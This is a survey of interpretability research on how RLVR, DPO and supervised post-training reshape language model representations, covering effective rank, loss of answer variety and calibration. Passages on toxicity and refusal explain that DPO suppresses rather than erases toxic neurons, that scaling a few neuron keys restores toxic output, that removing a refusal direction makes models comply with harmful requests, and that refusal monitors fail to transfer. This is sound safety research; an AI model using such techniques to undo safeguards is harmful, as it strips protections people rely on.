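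Probes on the original activations showed almost no change. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, turn and stage both scored 1.000 before and after training. The strategic situation, such as whether a player must block, went from 0.861 to 0.856, so the model played much better without representing strategy more clearly in these activations. The probes could not have detected whether training strengthened features that were already perfectly readable, which may make them easier for later layers to use. Still, training neither added nor erased the concepts that Nagar and Tan tested.

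They also tested which layers determine the move by taking 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copying activations at the answer position from one board to the other. With copying at layer 25, the model chose the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect, so the reorganized middle layers did not determine the model's choice, at least at the position where it answers. Training can therefore visibly rearrange a model's representations in ways that have little to do with why it plays better.

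The token position at which features are measured matters because reasoning happens while the model writes. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) finds that post-training changes the initial representation of a problem little, and that the larger shift comes during generation. According to its experiments, most of that shift comes from the meaning of the tokens the model has written. Measurements at the end of the prompt, like those of Du and colleagues and of Nagar and Tan, would miss this larger shift. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem with a sparse autoencoder designed to keep some features stable across neighbouring tokens, so that they can track reasoning through an answer.

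Training can also redirect an answer by changing token probabilities at only a few positions. *SRFT* (2025) compared token probabilities in Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training. Reinforcement learning changed them substantially at only a small subset of positions and had little effect on numbers and mathematical statements, while SFT changed them across the whole response. If one of these changes leads the model to start a new step or check earlier work, everything it writes afterward may differ, along with its hidden states. Studies that measure activations on each model's own answers count all of those later differences as changes in the network.

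| Study | Layers examined | Text used | Main change reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Several, mainly layer 27 of 28 | Same prompts | A few late features change strength |
| Shi and colleagues | Middle layer | Same general text and reasoning | Few features specific to reinforcement learning |
| Nagar and Tan | Eleven of 28 layers | Same prompts | Middle-layer maps change, probe scores do not |
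| Zhang and colleagues | Connections between all blocks | Each model's own answers | Stronger and more varied connections |
| Rahman and colleagues | Each layer in turn | Each model's own answers, for the probes | Clearer correctness signal, greater reliance on late layers |

The studies' results differ more by the text and measure used than by model size. On the same text, the set of features changes little. Larger differences appear when each model processes its own answers, or when researchers measure how much a component contributes to the output. A single model can show both small and large differences. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a parallel result in the weights, where a single leading component of the update recovered over 99 percent of the performance gain.

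Studies of short and moderate runs on small models suggest that RLVR makes limited changes to what a model represents and larger changes to when it uses those representations. The larger changes can fairly be called "restructuring", but these studies do not establish that RLVR replaces existing concepts with new ones. The clearest example is probably the arithmetic features that Du and colleagues found, which the base model already had but only the trained model kept active through an answer.

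## Compression of the representation space and loss of variety in answers

Reasoning training substantially changes only a few individual features, but slight changes along many directions can still alter the shape of the whole representation space. Some researchers link this new shape to less varied answers. After RLVR, a model solves more problems than its starting model on the first attempt, but it may solve fewer when both get hundreds of attempts.

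### Effective rank through one training pipeline

Li and colleagues measured effective rank during the post-training of Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model that the research institute AI2 built from Llama 3.1 using SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. At each checkpoint, they computed effective rank by applying the eigenvalue formula for RankMe to the last layer's representations of the final token in each of 15,000 passages of web text. Effective rank rose throughout SFT and DPO and fell throughout RLVR.

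Li and colleagues also tested the RLVR checkpoints on AMC-23, a set of problems from American mathematics competitions, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher at pass@16 than the post-DPO model it had started from, but lower at pass@256. They suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search more widely.

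To explain the rise during DPO, they compare its loss to contrastive learning, which trains image networks to pick out a matching image from non-matching ones. Write r₊ and r₋ for β times the change in log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers since the start of training. The DPO loss is then the average of

−log [ exp(r₊) / (exp(r₊) + exp(r₋)) ]

which is a contrastive loss with a single non-matching example. Contrastive training is known to raise effective rank in image networks as they learn to separate examples. The analogy is incomplete, though. Contrastive losses for images usually compare the representations themselves, while DPO compares the probabilities of two answers and can separate those without spreading the representations out. Rank also rose during SFT, which has no rejected answers, so contrast can't be the only cause.

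The rise in effective rank is evidence that DPO, at least in Tülu, did more than add one fixed steering vector. Adding the same vector to every representation shifts them all equally, which leaves their covariance, and so their effective rank, unchanged.

Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational, and the post-training result comes from one pipeline. The three stages used different data and started from different models, so these differences, rather than the loss function, may have made rank rise or fall. They also measured rank on web text but variety on mathematics problems. Researchers could test for causation by holding rank steady during RLVR, perhaps with a penalty like the one that prevented collapse in PPO agents, and checking whether pass@256 still fell.

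### Why a fall in rank is ambiguous

The directions with the most variance are not necessarily the ones a model needs. Li and colleagues tested this on pretrained models, before any post-training, by either keeping only the ten highest-variance directions or removing them. The models then answered four-option science questions from SciQ, where guessing scores about 0.25.

| Model | All directions | Only the top ten | Without the top ten |
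|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.838 | 0.225 | 0.849 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.896 | 0.202 | 0.893 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.970 | 0.155 | 0.966 |

The top ten directions were useless on their own, and the models did about as well without them. The information needed for these questions must lie in the many directions with less variance, so a training method that removed those could do serious damage.

A drop in effective rank doesn't show whether information has been lost. Suppose a cloud of representations has one leading direction with a variance of 1 and a hundred small directions with a variance of 0.01 each, which gives a RankMe of 20. Doubling the variance of the leading direction lowers RankMe to 8.8 but leaves every small direction intact. Halving the variance of all the small directions also lowers it to 8.8, as does erasing 41 of them, but only the erasure necessarily destroys information.

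During pretraining, models often improve as their effective rank falls. In the Pythia and OLMo-2 models, effective rank dropped quickly at first, grew two- to threefold while the models learned common short phrases, then shrank again. Most of the progress on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, came in this last phase. Across checkpoints, the correlation between effective rank and SciQ accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.89, though any two quantities that drift during training tend to correlate.

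Li and colleagues analysed a small model that suggests how learning can lower effective rank. The model had fewer dimensions than classes, and some classes were much more common. Its representations first spread out to separate the common classes. When it later learned the rare ones, it had no spare dimensions, so it represented them mostly along the direction that already had the most variance. This lowered effective rank even though the model was learning to distinguish more classes.

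Rank can also rise in a model that is degrading, so neither a rise nor a fall in rank shows by itself whether a model has improved or degraded. Evidence that RLVR makes a model lose capabilities has to come from tests of what the model can still do.

### How the ranking reverses with more attempts

If each sampled answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers estimate the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in a given number of attempts, then average it over problems. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another problem 2 percent of the time, and training changes these rates to 80 and 0.1 percent. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 11 to 40 percent. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, for an average of 99.7 percent. The trained model nearly always solves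 the first but solves the second only 23 percent of the time, for an average of 61 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell.

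Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's answers about as much probability per token as its own most likely answers. That comparison used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model, so it is weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths. It is also easier to show that the gap between the models is smaller at large k than to show that training added no new solutions, because a base model with a success rate of one in a thousand will often succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. Whether such a solution counts as "already present" is partly a matter of definition.

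By contrast, training on a stronger model's written reasoning raised the whole pass@k curve well above the base model's. This fits the fact that supervised training can teach a model answers it would practically never sample.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model had only become more confident. If RLVR had just multiplied the last layer's scores by a constant, a higher sampling temperature would exactly undo the change. When they raised the temperature until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The narrowing therefore involves a change in which answers are likely as well as a more concentrated distribution.

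### Interference between problems

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, which traces the narrowing to interference, expresses it as the effect of one update, on answer y to problem x, on the log-probability of answer y′ to a different problem x′:

change in log π(y′|x′) ≈ η · A · K

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage of y, and K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Reinforcing a correct answer to one problem makes the answer to the other less likely if K is negative and more likely if K is positive.

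To measure this, the researchers collected the base model's answers to the training problems and tracked their probability during GRPO training. The correct answers became steadily less likely. Updates also had a growing effect on problems outside the training batch, and average pass@256 on four mathematics benchmarks fell below the base model's after about 300 steps. As with the game agents that collapsed, clipping offered little protection. Violations of the clip limit stayed stable for answers in the batch but increased outside it.

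The clearest case of lost variety comes from Qwen2.5-Math models, which sometimes write a program to solve a problem and sometimes reason in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems, so GRPO reinforced it until the models seldom wrote programs. Coverage fell on Minerva, where programs had been more accurate at the start of training, because the models applied the preference they had learned from the training problems.

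In the same study, GRPO did worse than the base model at large k in ten of twelve comparisons, across three models and four benchmarks, and better in two. A modified method called SELF trains only on problems that the model's most likely answer gets wrong, and penalizes the model for making the base model's answers improbable. SELF beat the base model at large k in nine of the twelve comparisons, usually with first-attempt accuracy close to GRPO's. Rewarding correct answers therefore need not reduce coverage, although the overall result does not show whether the change in problems or the change in penalty matters more.

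Problems that the model never solves still give GRPO no signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle to extending a model's abilities, and argues that training needs some external structure before the reward can be informative on such problems.

### Longer training and stricter grading

Some researchers think the negative results come from training runs that were too short and too narrow. In the ProRL project, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, and they claim in their paper's title that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ProRL researchers found new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged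 some loss of capacity measured by pass@k. ProRL is therefore a counterexample to the claim that RLVR never adds anything, but it is weaker evidence that long training prevents narrowing.

Wen and colleagues instead object that pass@k counts answers that are correct by luck. A base model with a thousand attempts may reach the right number through faulty reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to it) are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RLVR, and used a smaller reasoning model to judge every chain of thought several times.

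The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as usual, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The lead was much less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC-23, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

The researchers also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20 percent of a model's chains of thought are sound, and sound chains reach the right answer 90 percent of the time while flawed ones do so 10 percent of the time. The overall success rate is then 26 percent. With GRPO's scaling and a large group of samples, sound chains get an average weight of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning on average. But a flawed chain that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.69. In the researchers' own training run, the model eventually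 got nearly all the easy training questions right, but a substantial share of those answers still contained faulty reasoning.

Luck probably explains part of the dispute but can't explain all of it. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal on programming problems, where an answer has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. They also read the reasoning on AIME 2024 problems that a model solved less than 5 percent of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of six such problems (they excluded a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six. These counts are too small to settle the matter. An automated judge can check far more answers, but it may mark down terse solutions that skip steps, which base models might write more often.

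Reweighting could explain even a lasting lead on CoT-Pass@K. If sound solutions are extremely rare in the base model and training makes them common, the trained model will stay ahead at any number of attempts researchers can practically run.

### Keeping the gain without the narrowing

Zhang, Lu and colleagues resolved part of this dispute in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its first-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then changed how the base model generated answers, without training it further, to see which changes would reproduce the gain.

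Sharpening the base model's output distribution alone did not reproduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Power sampling, which approximately draws answers from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain on MATH-500 in three pairs of models. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement. With power sampling, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 percent on the 2024 problems and 13.8 percent on the 2025 ones, compared with about 23 percent on both after reinforcement learning. The sampler worked poorly on long answers, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 percent, so an exact sampler might do better. But always choosing the base model's most likely next token, which avoids that sampler, also reached only 16.7 and 13.3 percent, respectively.

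Borrowing a few of the trained model's tokens worked much better. The researchers ran both models side by side and generated text with the base model, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the trained model's habitual first word, recovered 35 percent alone. The trained model also uses "Wait" often, but inserting it by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5 percent, so the word's benefit depends on where it appears.

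The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. With more attempts, the hybrid pulled ahead:

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
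| Qwen3-4B | Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | After reinforcement learning | 28.3 | 50.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 72.5 |

A random mix of complete answers from the two 4-billion-parameter models, in proportions that matched the hybrid's first-attempt accuracy, reached only 61.5 percent at 256 attempts. The hybrid's advantage therefore comes from combining the models within each answer.

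These results make it hard to argue that RLVR only sharpens outputs, at least on difficult problems. They also show that the gain in accuracy can be separated from most of the loss in variety, although the two had seemed to be a single change. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that RLVR creates reasoning paths the base model lacked. At 256 attempts, the hybrid scored 5.9 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter base model, but the confidence interval just included zero. Each attempt also takes more compute because the hybrid runs two models at every token.

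### Reasoning models as text-embedding models

If reasoning training makes a model's representations richer, those representations should also be useful for tasks other than reasoning. Chan and colleagues tested this in January 2026 with embedding models, which search engines use to find relevant documents. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, and texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Developers often build these models by giving a language model further contrastive training, so Chan and colleagues applied the same contrastive training to base models and to their reasoning-trained versions.

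They scored the results on two collections of embedding tasks, one multilingual and one for code, and on BRIGHT, a search test whose queries require reasoning. These are the differences in points between the embedding model built from the reasoning model and the one built from its starting model, averaged over three seeds:

| Starting model | Reasoning training | Multilingual | Code | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
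| Qwen2.5-0.5B | RLVR | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | RLVR | −0.19 | −0.26 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Prolonged RLVR (ProRL) | +0.06 | +0.40 | +0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | −0.06 | +0.67 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | SFT | −12.03 | +0.99 | +0.65 |

RLVR made almost no difference. The supervised model lost 12 points on the multilingual tasks, but it is the only supervised model compared and came from a different training project, so the training method may not fully explain the contrast.

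The geometry may explain why RLVR had so little effect. Even after prolonged RLVR, the overall layout of the space stayed close to the starting model's, and a linear classifier trained to recognize news topics in the starting model also worked well on the RLVR-trained model. Local neighbourhoods changed more. With five neighbours per token, the average overlap was 0.455, or about three shared neighbours. In a supervised comparison, it was 0.052, or less than one shared neighbour.

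Contrastive training then brought the overall layouts even closer together but left the neighbour overlap at 0.451, so Chan and colleagues call the local change irreversible. That may be too strong, because two embedding models trained from the same starting point with different seeds would also differ in some neighbours. Their overlap would be the proper baseline.

Effective rank can fall while the global layout stays stable, because changes in low-variance directions barely affect CKA. The embedding scores are better evidence of whether content was lost. If RLVR had erased distinctions of meaning that the embedding tasks rely on, contrastive training would have had to rebuild them, and the embedding models would probably have scored lower.

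### When compression is abstraction and when it is loss

Compression is useful when a model stops separating inputs that call for the same response, or packs its distinctions into fewer directions while keeping them readable. This seems to happen late in pretraining, when the models answered more questions correctly as the rank of their representations fell. Compression is harmful when it discards a distinction that still matters for some problem. For example, ordinary language and programs were interchangeable enough on the training set for a Qwen model to neglect one of them, but they were not interchangeable on Minerva.

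The same change can therefore sharpen or disrupt a model's representations, depending on the problems the model is given afterward. A narrower model may be strictly better for someone who wants a single answer to a typical question. But a system that samples hundreds of programs and keeps one that passes its tests needs the rare solutions, and so does any later round of reinforcement learning.

A lower pass@256 does not show that the hidden layers have lost anything. In the example with two problems, training cut one success rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. A change in a few early choices could produce that drop even if the model retained everything it needed for the solution. A simple test would be to ask the Qwen model explicitly to write a program. If its accuracy returned, the method would have been intact but unused. The embedding results and the small number of tokens behind the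 gain both make disuse more likely than erasure in RLVR runs of ordinary length, whereas a game agent whose last layer has died has no such method left to recover.

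## What preference training preserves and what it rewrites

After reasoning training, a method that a model no longer uses is more likely to remain in the network than to be erased. Whether an ability remains matters more for preference tuning, because developers often use it to stop a model from doing something. A model that has stopped writing insults may have lost the ability, or may still have it and rarely use it. If it still has the ability, someone with access to the weights may be able to bring the insults back.

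### Toxic output after DPO

An early answer came from GPT-2 Medium, a small model that was already old at the time. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first looked for the parts of the network that produce toxic text. Each of its 24 layers has a feed-forward block with 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the representation x:

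block output = Σᵢ mᵢ · vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(kᵢ · x)

The function g keeps positive values almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments, then selected the value vectors closest to it in direction. Many of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

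They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one deliberately toxic. Toxicity fell to 0.208. Yet every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were essentially unchanged. The model activated these vectors less strongly because training had shifted the representations arriving at the corresponding neurons, so that they matched the toxic keys less well.

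Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset, and it came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on the test prompts, meaning their activations were slightly negative. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and training changes its value vector by −d, the neuron contributes an extra 0.1d. Thousands of such contributions can move a representation a long way even though no single weight has changed much.

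To show that the model could still produce toxic text, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency compared with the DPO model. Multiplying a key by ten doesn't change the sign of kᵢ · x, so, bias terms aside, the same inputs activate the neuron about ten times as strongly, although Lee and colleagues describe the change as enlarging the region of inputs that activates the neurons. Since these inputs could already activate the neurons before the scaling, the offset had weakened the neurons without silencing them. Scaling the same keys in the original GPT-2 would show how much of the returning toxicity comes from undoing DPO and how much from the stronger activation.

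### Which neurons carry the change

Later work kept the idea of a distributed shift but revised the role of the toxic neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 Medium and three larger models. They then set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activation after DPO. If lower activation of the toxic neurons explained the drop in toxicity, changing those neurons alone should reproduce it.

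| Average toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| 256 most toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| All toxicity-reducing neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and 2 to 17 percent in the other models. The rest of the effect is spread across the whole network. After DPO, 52 to 58 percent of all neurons pushed the representation less towards toxicity, and the remainder pushed it more. The drop in toxicity is the small difference between the large, opposing effects of these two groups.

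Yang and colleagues sort the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Together, the groups include every neuron that moved in the right direction, about 239,000 in Llama, so they are not four separate mechanisms. Changing all four groups reduces toxicity more than DPO does in two models, partly because the experiment leaves out the neurons that moved the other way. In Llama, changing only the positively active toxic neurons, the kind the earlier study examined, lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488. Most of the total reduction came from neurons with negative activations or with value vectors that point away from toxicity.

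The researchers also imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. In Llama this gave a toxicity of 0.241, the same as DPO, though the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well.

Both studies support the view that preference training bypasses toxic behaviour rather than erasing it, though the second suggests that the bypass is harder to locate and perhaps easier to disrupt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a disturbance almost anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back, but they did not test this directly. Their results cover only toxicity, which has a clear vocabulary, and the responses in each DPO pair differed in little else. A more complicated preference may change the network differently.

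In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the facts. In a separate comparison of fine-tuned models with their base versions, they found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

### Factual knowledge

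Developers want to suppress toxicity but preserve factual knowledge. The broadest test of whether that knowledge survives is *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), which compares the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's finished Instruct version and with a version that received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The paper repeats much of this work on Mistral-7B.

To find where a model handles a fact, researchers paired true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They used activation patching, which here meant copying one vector at a time from the true statement to the false one. They repeated this for every layer and token to map how strongly each vector moved the model's output towards "TRUE". In each version of Llama, vectors copied at the city, the country and the last token had a strong effect,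 while those copied elsewhere had little.

Across seven sets of statements, the base and Instruct maps had correlations of 0.980 to 0.998. The highest correlation was for a set of facts taken from the SFT data, included to check that the result also held for training material. The correlations for the SFT version were almost the same.

These correlations are a little less impressive than they look. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which left much of each map blank, and the blank areas match. Individual cells still differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps also show where information about a fact affects the verdict, which is not quite the same as where the weights store it. Any model that reads the city name and answers at the end would have a roughly similar map. The result does rule out a wholesale relocation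 of factual processing.

A second experiment tested the content of the activations by copying them between models. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained models, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use. A researcher who studies only the base model could therefore miss part of how the finished model represents a fact.

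### The truth direction

For truth, the researchers used the difference-of-means direction described by Marks and Tegmark. They fitted it on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth, so a probe that had only learned something peculiar to statements about cities would fail on chemical elements. These are the accuracies for Llama, in percent:

| Test statements | Base probe, base model | Base probe, SFT model | Base probe, Instruct model | Instruct probe, Instruct model |
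|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 85.3 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| Spanish translations | 97.2 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 95.2 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 95.6 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| Element symbols | 92.0 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Average | 89.5 | 91.3 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

A probe fitted before post-training thus works as well on the finished model as a new one does, and slightly better than it works on the base model. The same happens in Mistral, where the base probe averages 86.3 percent on the base model and 89.0 percent on the Instruct model. Du, Li and colleagues conclude only that the direction survives, but their figures are also weak evidence of mild feature sharpening. The evidence is weak because most of Llama's gain comes from the cities, and the base model may just process bare statements less consistently.

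The direction also kept its influence on the model's answers. Adding or subtracting it moves the answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". In the Instruct model, the base model's direction produced 66 to 90 percent of the largest possible change, and the Instruct model's own direction produced 62 to 88 percent. So post-training left this distinction in place and connected to the output, at least when the task is to judge a plain statement. This test wouldn't detect a model that bypasses the distinction only when it agrees with its user.

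### The refusal direction

The results were different for refusal. Arditi and colleagues had previously found that a single direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Du, Li and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the average activations over 128 harmless requests from the average over 128 harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the two trained models.

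They then tested each direction on 100 new harmless requests and 100 new harmful ones. Adding a refusal direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful ones. The table gives the percentage of answers that opened with a refusal.

| Model | Direction | Harmless requests, direction added | Harmful requests, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
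| Base | None | 1 | 21 |
| Base | Its own | 59 | 17 |
| SFT | None | 1 | 99 |
| SFT | Its own | 100 | 79 |
| SFT | Base model's | 85 | 99 |
| Instruct | None | 0 | 98 |
| Instruct | Its own | 100 | 1 |
| Instruct | SFT model's | 98 | 36 |
| Instruct | Base model's | 8 | 95 |

Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model made it refuse only 8 percent of harmless requests, compared with 98 percent for the SFT model's direction. Removing the base model's direction from the Instruct model also had little effect. A refusal monitor built on the base model would be almost useless on the Instruct model.

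Post-training may have built a new link between harmful subjects and refusing, rather than rotated an existing refusal direction. The base model refused only 21 percent of harmful requests, and removing its own direction barely lowered that figure. That direction is the average difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests, and it may mostly reflect their subject matter.

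Two details of the method also make the contrast look starker. For each Llama model, the researchers chose the most effective token position, which was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. A low cosine similarity between these directions therefore partly reflects the different token positions. The researchers also added each vector at its original length, so a shorter base vector would have had a weaker effect. Removing a direction doesn't depend on the vector's length, so the 95 percent in the last row is the more reliable result.

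The size of the change varies across models. In Gemma-2-9B, the base direction caused refusals of 9 percent of harmless requests, compared with 75 percent for the chat model's own direction. In the much smaller Qwen-1.5-0.5B, the figures were 27 and 68 percent. Removing the base direction from the Qwen chat model cut refusals of harmful requests from 85 to 13 percent, almost as much as removing the chat model's own direction. The researchers count both models as failures of transfer, but the Qwen result looks more like a partial success.

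### What the SFT model can and cannot show

AI2 trained the SFT model from the base model on its own Tülu 3 data. Meta trained the Instruct model separately from the same base, first on its own supervised data and then on preferences. Any difference between the two models therefore mixes the effect of preference training with the effect of different supervised data, so the table should not be read as a sequence in which SFT creates the refusal direction and preference training then adjusts it.

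The comparison shows that a model can acquire a strong refusal direction without any preference training, so supervised training was probably enough to produce most of the new direction. Two separate pipelines also produced directions similar enough that one model's direction can trigger refusals in the other, which means the new direction can't be an accident of one company's data.

The 85 percent in the fifth row is harder to explain, because the base direction made the SFT model refuse harmless requests more often than it made the base model refuse them. Du, Li and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is unusually ready to refuse, and that the preference stage in the Instruct model's training may have reduced this tendency. That is plausible, since preference data often penalizes needless refusals, but the sibling problem prevents us from testing it with these models. Meta's supervised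 data may have been more permissive from the start.

A cleaner test would follow one model through each stage of its training pipeline. AI2's Tülu models allow this, and the study that found effective rank rising during DPO used them this way. Fitting truth and refusal directions at the checkpoint from each stage would show which stage changes them. Until someone does this, most of what Du, Li and colleagues report is evidence about post-training as a whole.

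### Confidence after preference training

A model is well calibrated if the answers to which it assigns 80 percent probability are right about 80 percent of the time, and likewise at other levels of probability. Pretrained models tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models trained by RLHF or DPO become overconfident and tend to put nearly all their probability on one option, whether or not it is correct. OpenAI had reported a similar loss of calibration in GPT-4 after RLHF.

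*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) traces the problem to the DPO loss, which fits the probability that one answer is preferred over another rather than the probability of the answer itself. A small calculation shows how far apart these can be. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and people prefer the first in 70 percent of comparisons. Supervised training on the preferred answers would settle at 70 percent. The DPO loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7, where m is the increase in the gap between the two log-probabilities. The odds of the first answer then grow by a factor of

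(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, this is about 4,800, so the model ends up giving the first answer a probability of 99.98 percent and the second almost zero. An ideal RLHF run with the same β would end with the same probabilities. Real training moves towards these probabilities but stops well short of them. Squeezing, which shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely, can add to this shift.

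Du, Li and colleagues looked for the cause in entropy neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward block and favour no particular token. These neurons make the final representation longer, so the normalization step shrinks everything else and the model's predictions become less certain. Of the ten clearest entropy neurons in each base model, eight to ten were also on the trained model's list of entropy neurons, with nearly the same properties. This suggests that preference training did not rebuild the mechanism.

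This shows that training didn't replace the neurons or rewrite their output weights, but it may have made them less active. The researchers identified the neurons from weights alone, and the toxicity experiments show that DPO can change what neurons do while barely changing their weights. Measuring the neurons' activations on the same text before and after training would show whether they became less active.

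### Whether the uncertainty is still there inside

Many recent studies test whether a model that sounds overconfident has a better estimate of its own correctness in its hidden layers. The usual method is to train a probe on those layers to predict whether the model's answer is correct, then compare the probe's score with the confidence the model states in words. A common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers of similar confidence.

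In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model trained to forecast news events was right 70 percent of the time when it stated a probability of 93 percent, and 44 percent of the time when it stated 75 percent. Its expected calibration error was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe on its 21st layer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports the same pattern for a reasoning model answering factual questions, with a probe placed between the reasoning and the answer staying well calibrated on tests it had not been trained on.

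*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests where the signal may get lost. Probes beat stated confidence in all three domains tested, and the information was easiest to read in the middle layers, around the 16th to the 24th. Calibration often got worse in the last layers. This would fit a network that forms a reasonable estimate of its own reliability but fails to express it in its output.

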